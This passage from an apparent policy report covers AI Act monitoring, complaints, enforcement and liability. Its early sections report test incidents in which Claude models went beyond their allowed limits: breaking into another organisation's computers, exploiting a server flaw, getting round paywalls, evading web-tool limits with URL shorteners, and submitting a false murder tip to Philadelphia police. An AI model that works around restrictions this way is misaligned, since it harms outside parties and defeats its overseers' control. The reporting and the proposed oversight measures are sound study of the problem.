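*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research activities, and both companies' models were undergoing tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, but it is much harder to defend once the model has broken into another organisation's computers, because that organisation suffers the same harm whether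 or not the model was on sale.

### Finding out what an agent has done

The models in these incidents were working as agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. An agent may search the web, run programs, send messages and fill in forms. Monitoring only its answers can miss harm caused by an action partway through the task.

Finding such incidents can be difficult even for a company with all the records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across this set in August while preparing material for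 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four had the same cause. An evaluation partner had told Claude during tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

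The January incident was discovered in August because the transcripts still existed. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, nobody could have found it this way. The records came from internal tests, so keeping them raised fewer privacy problems than keeping customers' conversations would. Having a Claude model review Claude's transcripts is practical at this scale, but the reviewer might overlook the same things as the model it reviews. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts would help to check the model's review.

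A month later, the company published a second report, on less severe behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
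- using services that shorten web addresses to evade the limits of Claude's own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact of the cases it had found to be minimal, and notified each agency. Most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

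In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

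Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's (2026) *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after the model had sent the form. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks on a false lead.

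The delay is striking because Anthropic had made the model, set the task and held the records, and no contract or trade secret prevented it from checking them. The police had the form but no way of knowing that a machine had sent it. A simple rule, such as notifying a person whenever a model in a test submits a form on a real website, could have alerted Anthropic the same day. Better still, the test could have used copies of websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

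### Agents that act across several organisations

Suppose the vendor turns the housing assistant into an agent. With an applicant's permission, it requests payslips through an employer's website, asks the landlord to confirm the rent and downloads a tax statement. It takes 30 actions per application and handles 200 applications a month in each municipality, for a total of 6,000 actions. If it gets one action in 1,000 wrong, it makes 6 mistakes a month in each municipality, or 240 across all 40. Many of these mistakes are in other organisations' systems.

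Each organisation would see only part of a mistake. If the agent sends a landlord the wrong tenant's income, the landlord sees an odd message, the municipality sees a completed task, and the model provider may see nothing if it stores no conversations. The tenant may never learn of it. The landlord and the employer are not deployers and have no contract with the vendor, so the reporting arrangements described earlier do not cover them.

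The AI Act fits such systems awkwardly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly separated roles. They also doubt that accuracy, one of the Act's main requirements, suits agents, because many agent tasks have no single correct result. Their example is an agent that must weigh efficiency, equity and local priorities when allocating scarce housing assistance. A municipality using such an agent could still count definite errors, such as a message to the wrong person, but it would have to decide for itself what counts as a good allocation.

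It may also be unclear whether an agent is high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its documents and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible. A welfare office that uses a general-purpose assistant to assess applications may become its provider under Article 25.

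Much of the monitoring has to happen before an action takes effect, because an agent can't take back a message or a submitted form. The vendor could let the housing agent read documents on its own but require a caseworker's approval before it sends, submits or deletes anything. If only 2 of the 30 actions per application need approval and each approval takes half a minute, the checks take a municipality's caseworkers a little over 3 hours a month. Caseworkers may start approving these requests, too, without reading them, so the municipality should test them with a few invented requests that contain errors.

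The other organisations need to know whom they are dealing with. The agent could identify itself in every message, name the municipality and give a contact address and a reference number. If the vendor and the municipality both logged that number, they could trace a landlord's complaint to the action that caused it and the model version that took it. The Philadelphia police had none of this information, so they could not have told Anthropic about the false tip even if someone had noticed it in July.

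## Complaints, enforcement and liability

People affected by the housing tool can report harm that neither the vendor nor the municipality has noticed. But they first have to know that the tool exists and what it did in their case, and they need somewhere to complain. If nobody acts on their complaints, regulators and courts can intervene, and someone may be held liable.

### What applicants may know, and where they can complain

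Once the deployer duties begin, the municipality must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Recital 93 of the AI Act adds that the notice should state the tool's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

That right is in Article 86, which covers most of the listed high-risk uses. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

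A good explanation can also expose a fault. Suppose a municipality writes, "The tool counted your overtime of €310 in March as regular income, which put you €90 over the limit. A caseworker agreed." An applicant who worked overtime only in March can see the mistake at once, but could not if the letter said only, "You do not meet the income conditions."

Article 86 leaves out some people, such as a family that gives up after a request for extra proof and may never receive a decision it could ask to have explained. The GDPR already offers a partial alternative. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover a housing recommendation that caseworkers confirm at a glance. The applicant could then demand human review and meaningful information about the tool's logic.

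Applicants can complain to the municipality, which national law usually requires to reconsider a contested decision. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, such as a tenants' advice centre that has seen ten similar letters, can also complain to the market surveillance authority. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell the complainant about progress or the outcome within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. An applicant whose complaint concerns personal data may therefore find a complaint to that authority more effective.

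### What a complaints channel must record

If a municipality only answers and files each complaint, it may treat every applicant fairly but miss a pattern across complaints. To use complaints as data, it has to record the same facts about each one.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Date of the decision and version of the tool | Comparing complaints before and after an update |
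| The applicant's own account, plus a category | Counting known problems and noticing new ones |
| The tool's recommendation and the caseworker's decision | Separating the tool's errors from the caseworker's |
| The result, including rejected and withdrawn complaints | Telling more errors from more complaining |
| How the complaint arrived | Noticing that one route has stopped working |
| Changes to letters or complaint forms | Explaining sudden rises and falls |

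Rejected complaints help to explain a rise in upheld ones, though they are easy to leave out of the statistics. Suppose a municipality normally receives 20 complaints a quarter and upholds 5, or 25%. If a clearer letter makes everyone twice as likely to complain, the municipality receives 40 and upholds 10, still 25%. If the tool instead makes twice as many errors, upheld complaints also rise to 10, but rejected ones stay at 15, so the municipality upholds 10 of 25, or 40%. Upheld complaints double in both cases, so the municipality needs the number of rejected complaints to tell the two apart.

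Advice centres, ombudsmen and courts also receive complaints. The municipality should ask them at least twice a year how many they have received, since people who distrust the welfare office may never complain to it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authorities failed to act on complaints and internal warnings about how they treated parents who received childcare benefits.

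From 2013 the authorities used a risk classification model, examined in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), to score benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who did not learn why the model had selected them. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty found that applicants without it received higher risk scores, as reported in DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

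The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also investigated entire groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used. Under a strict reading of the law, a small error or a missing payment could cost a family a full year's benefit, and the authorities then demanded tens of thousands of euros back. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but parents with minor paperwork mistakes would still have faced financial ruin.

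| Date | Signal or response |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The authorities stop benefits for parents who use one childminding agency; parents object |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authorities, warns in a memo that they acted wrongly and should compensate parents |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families and recommends compensation |
| November 2019 | An official committee finds institutional bias in the treatment of these parents |
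| July 2020 | The data protection authority finds the use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry calls the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice |
| January 2021 | The government resigns |

The committee made its finding more than five years after the first objections and more than two years after Palmen's memo. Officials could treat each objection as a dispute about one family's papers. A register that sorted objections by agency, nationality and type of error might have revealed the pattern much earlier. But Palmen and the ombudsman had already described part of the problem in 2017, so by then the authorities mainly lacked someone who was required to respond. A municipality's procedure should therefore name the person who must answer an internal warning, set a deadline, and require the warning to be sent outside the office if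 that person misses it.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reported that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers had been falsely accused of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, but that figure is now disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Each had received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this as well, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry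 is not asking for the money back.

Redress has taken longer than it took for the harm to come to light. By the end of June 2026, officials had finished nearly all the full assessments and were speeding up payments for additional damage, according to a government progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). In October, Palmen, now the state secretary responsible for redress, hoped to finish by the end of 2027. Thousands of objections were still open and the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

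Paying €30,000 to each of the 232 families in the ombudsman's investigation in 2017 would have cost about €7 million. The state would have had to pay more than that, because many other families had already suffered by then, but an earlier response would have spared later victims.

The group of people with claims may still grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a judgment holding the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. A week later, three members of parliament asked the government about the judgment (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). A complaints register that lists only applicants would leave out these children.

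### What the authorities can demand

Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can require the vendor's documents and the data sets used to develop the tool. It can inspect premises unannounced and, as a last resort, examine the source code. An equality body or data protection authority has narrower powers under Article 77, and the Omnibus changed how it must use them.

Originally, such a body could ask the provider or deployer directly for documents kept under the Act. Under the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended text, it asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body that suspects the housing tool delays applicants with foreign names can ask the authority for the FRIA, the vendor's test results and the monitoring plan.

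The new procedure may spare companies duplicate requests, and the authorities must now help each other. But an equality body depends on how quickly another regulator acts, and "without undue delay" doesn't specify a number of days. The equality body can still use any direct powers it has under other laws.

These powers are also less useful when records are missing. If no municipality has compared waiting times, the equality body cannot obtain a comparison. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the tool. Such a test could show that the tool requests extra proof too often, but not how many families gave up afterwards.

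Many national authorities may not be ready to use these powers, since their late start was one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties. Authorities also need staff who can examine a model. Member states must report on their authorities' funding and staff every two years. The next report is due in August 2027, four months before the duties for listed high-risk uses begin. Some authorities already have work, because people can now complain about banned practices and chatbots that do not disclose that they are AI.

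### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to regulate hiring software mainly through disclosure. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law sets no maximum gap between those rates.

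For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Total | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 thought the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance".

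Only 9 of the 386 published ratios between groups' selection rates fell below the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Before the study began, one employer removed an audit with two ratios below the threshold, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

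The sample came from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other jobs. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Even so, the results suggest that published audits are a poor guide to how hiring tools perform in general.

Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City staff had neither followed their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

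The state auditors also tested the complaints line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. If the line lost real complaints at the same rate, people would have tried to complain only about eight times, so misrouting alone can't explain the low number. A more likely reason is that candidates rarely know enough to complain. The city's page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites reports about employers that used a tool without the required audit, but most candidates cannot tell whether an employer used such a tool.

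The city has a similar problem with its own systems. A follow-up by the comptroller found that the city had no complete list of its agencies' AI tools, relied on agencies to report what they used, and had no formal process for handling public concerns. It had begun to assess risks, but partly on a voluntary basis. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city was due to have a new office for algorithmic accountability by June 2026, which is supposed to handle complaints. By September the city had funded six positions but announced little else.

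The AI Act avoids part of this problem by requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3), so outsiders can see which providers claim the exemption. The Omnibus kept this duty but deleted the field in which providers summarised their reasons. A regulator should check a sample of these exemptions instead of waiting for complaints from people who may not know that the system exists.

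### Fines

The AI Act sets upper limits for fines, as amounts or as shares of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Larger companies: whichever is higher | Small and medium-sized companies: whichever is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

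For a breach in the second row, the maximum fine is €600,000 for a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million and €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. The Omnibus extended the lower limits in the last two rows to companies slightly above the small and medium-sized category. It also introduced penalties for refusing the cooperation owed to a customer that has become the new provider.

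The second row covers the deployer's monitoring duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA under Article 27, so national law has to set the penalty for a missing FRIA. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, and some municipalities may face no fine at all. A public body that is fined pays with public money, which goes back to the state. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The fine was about 0.02% of the expected cost of redress.

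Authorities must take into account whether a company reported its own breach. This gives the vendor a reason to come forward, but the Act does not specify how much lower the fine should be. Fines do not compensate the families, who need another legal basis for a claim.

### What the new product liability rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

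The directive supports monitoring. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from software under its control, including missing safety updates. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can demand the full amount from any of them.

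But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A recital expressly excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim on their own. A patient injured because of a faulty diagnostic system could claim under the directive, but a family that wrongly lost €400 a month in housing benefit could do so only if it proved that the loss had led to a harm the directive covers, such as diagnosed depression.

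For most harms from the housing tool, applicants must therefore rely on other laws. They can appeal to get the missing payments and may claim damages under national rules on public authorities or discrimination. If unlawful use of their data caused the harm, the GDPR allows claims for financial and non-financial damage. If a municipality and a vendor are both responsible under the GDPR, either can be required to pay the full amount and then recover the other's share. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

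### Mobley v. Workday

A US case is testing whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley sued Workday after employers that used its software rejected him for many jobs. He and other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software.

In 2024 the court allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, although Workday argues that it sells software and makes no hiring decisions. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes this partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability. If employers could hand their screening to a vendor that nobody could sue, applicants might have no effective claim against the company that designed the screening.

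On 22 June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday developed and ran the tools from its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). The court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination (law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). The court did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminated.

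In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over neutral practices with unequal effects, as two federal appeals courts have held (HR Dive). The US equal employment agency supported Mobley early in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using the unequal-effects theory of discrimination (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*), so private lawsuits now matter more.

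On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse broader class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case do not include age. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

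Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This proves little, because people who join a lawsuit like this have mostly been rejected. A useful comparison would cover all applicants and test whether older people did worse, relative to younger ones, at employers that used the feature than at those that did not. That would require combining the vendor's scores, the employers' decisions and the applicants' ages, which nobody seems to have done. If the court treats the missing data as the plaintiffs' problem, vendors will have less reason to collect it. If Workday loses, vendors may start monitoring their customers' results, or they may keep fewer records that a court could order them to hand over.

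### Whether joint liability encourages reporting

When the vendor and the municipality can both be liable, neither can safely ignore the other's mistakes, and the vendor cannot rely on a disclaimer the way Rite Aid's first vendor did. Shared liability gives both a reason to prevent harm, but not always a reason to report it.

The lease fault leads to 160 wrongful refusals a month. Assuming each claim costs €3,000, claims would total €480,000 if the municipality reported the fault after one month, informed everyone affected and all of them claimed. If it stayed silent for six months, the fault would harm 960 people, but if only 10% of them found out and claimed, the total would be €288,000. Claims would therefore cost €192,000 less if the municipality stayed silent, although the fault would harm 800 more people.

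Reporting is cheaper than staying silent if more than one in six of the people harmed would find out anyway, since a sixth of 960 is 160. Splitting the cost equally between the vendor and the municipality does not change this, because each would pay half under either option. Notices, explanations and complaints channels strengthen the incentive to report by helping people discover the harm for themselves. Doubling the compensation for concealed faults would also help, because it would lower the break-even point to one in twelve. In the example, staying silent would then cost €576,000.

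Sharing liability can weaken prevention. Suppose a yearly check costs €30,000 and avoids €50,000 in expected claims. A party that bears the whole liability would pay for the check. If each party bears half, each would save only €25,000, so neither would pay for the check alone. They can solve this by agreeing in their contract to share the cost.

The closest evidence comes from New York. *Null Compliance* estimates the theoretical maximum penalty for not publishing an audit at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost an employer much more. Lawyers may therefore advise employers that breaking the disclosure law is safer than publishing evidence against themselves. The auditors' accounts are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and they concern publication by one liable party rather than confidential reports between two liable parties.

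Experience with medical devices is more encouraging. US manufacturers can be sued over injuries, yet they filed most of the reports in the *BMJ* study on time. The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported, but it suggests that a clear legal duty with a deadline can work even when companies face liability.

Joint liability seems useful for getting providers and deployers to check the tool, but unreliable for getting them to disclose what they find. The law should require reports regardless of who will pay, reduce fines for prompt reporting and punish concealment more heavily. Applicants should keep their full claim in every case, because they had no part in any decision to stay silent.
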